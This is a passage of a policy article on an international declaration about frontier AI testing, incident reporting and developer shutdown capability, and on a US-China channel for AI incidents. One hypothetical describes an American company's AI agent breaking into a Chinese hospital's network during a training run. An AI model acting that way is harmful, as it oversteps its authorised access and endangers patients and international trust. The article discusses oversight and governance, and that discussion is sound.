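- **Common tests.** They will develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and methods.
- **Publication.** They will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public collection of material such as test results.
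- **Independent testing.** Developers will support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
- **Early warning.** Governments, researchers and developers will share information about serious incidents and signs of coming harm, and will work on rapid alert systems.
- **Shutdown.** Developers will have a way to stop models under their control, including during training and internal use.

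The promise to publish is probably the signatories' most useful commitment. If two institutes report the model version, safeguards and number of attempts in the same way, a third government can compare their results without rerunning the tests. That would be particularly valuable for a country like Sierra Leone, which is unlikely to build a testing institute as large as Britain's. The signatories want to share methods and results with more countries through an existing international network of testing bodies.

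The other promises are open to interpretation. Developers agreed to outside testing only in a way that fits "existing practices and arrangements", so a company may be able to keep doing what it already does. The signatories agreed to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation on early warning would help, but they did not say which incidents a company must report, how quickly, or to whom. Under these terms, OpenAI could have taken just as long to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

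The United States did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Their absence is a serious gap because most of the models that other governments want to test come from American and Chinese developers. OpenAI and Anthropic did sign, but they may find it difficult to keep their promises if the White House again asks them to withhold a model. The US government doesn't object to all reporting. In October, Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times.

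The French safety group CeSIA said that the call lacks enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to its contents but that it would "never work" without regulators to follow up. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties.

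These criticisms are fair, but a non-binding text can still be useful if it gives officials something specific to check. By November 2027, for instance, anyone could see whether the signatories had created the public collection and whether it contained comparable results. It would be much harder to tell whether a developer had supported outside testing "where appropriate".

Britain plans to continue the work when it chairs the G20, a group of leading economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a single set of global principles and standards, but Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". Allies may also disagree about how far to go. In Paris, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more technical cooperation but stressed that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews.

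### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have a separate channel for discussing AI incidents. The United States announced it on September 25, along with a wider "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping, Axios reported that month. The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November. Neither appears to have said publicly that it has used the channel for an incident.

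Unlike a joint test, the channel would be for explaining incidents quickly. Suppose an American company's agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network during a training run. Chinese investigators might trace the attack to the United States and conclude that the American government was behind it. A quick message could tell them that the attack was accidental, when it started and how to block it, without revealing anything about the model's design.

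China would have good reason to doubt such a message, because a government could also describe deliberate spying as an accident. The Americans could make it more credible by listing the affected machines and when the agent entered them, which Chinese investigators could compare with their own logs. American officials would first need those details from the developer, and in the Medicare case OpenAI took 29 days to send such details to an ally.
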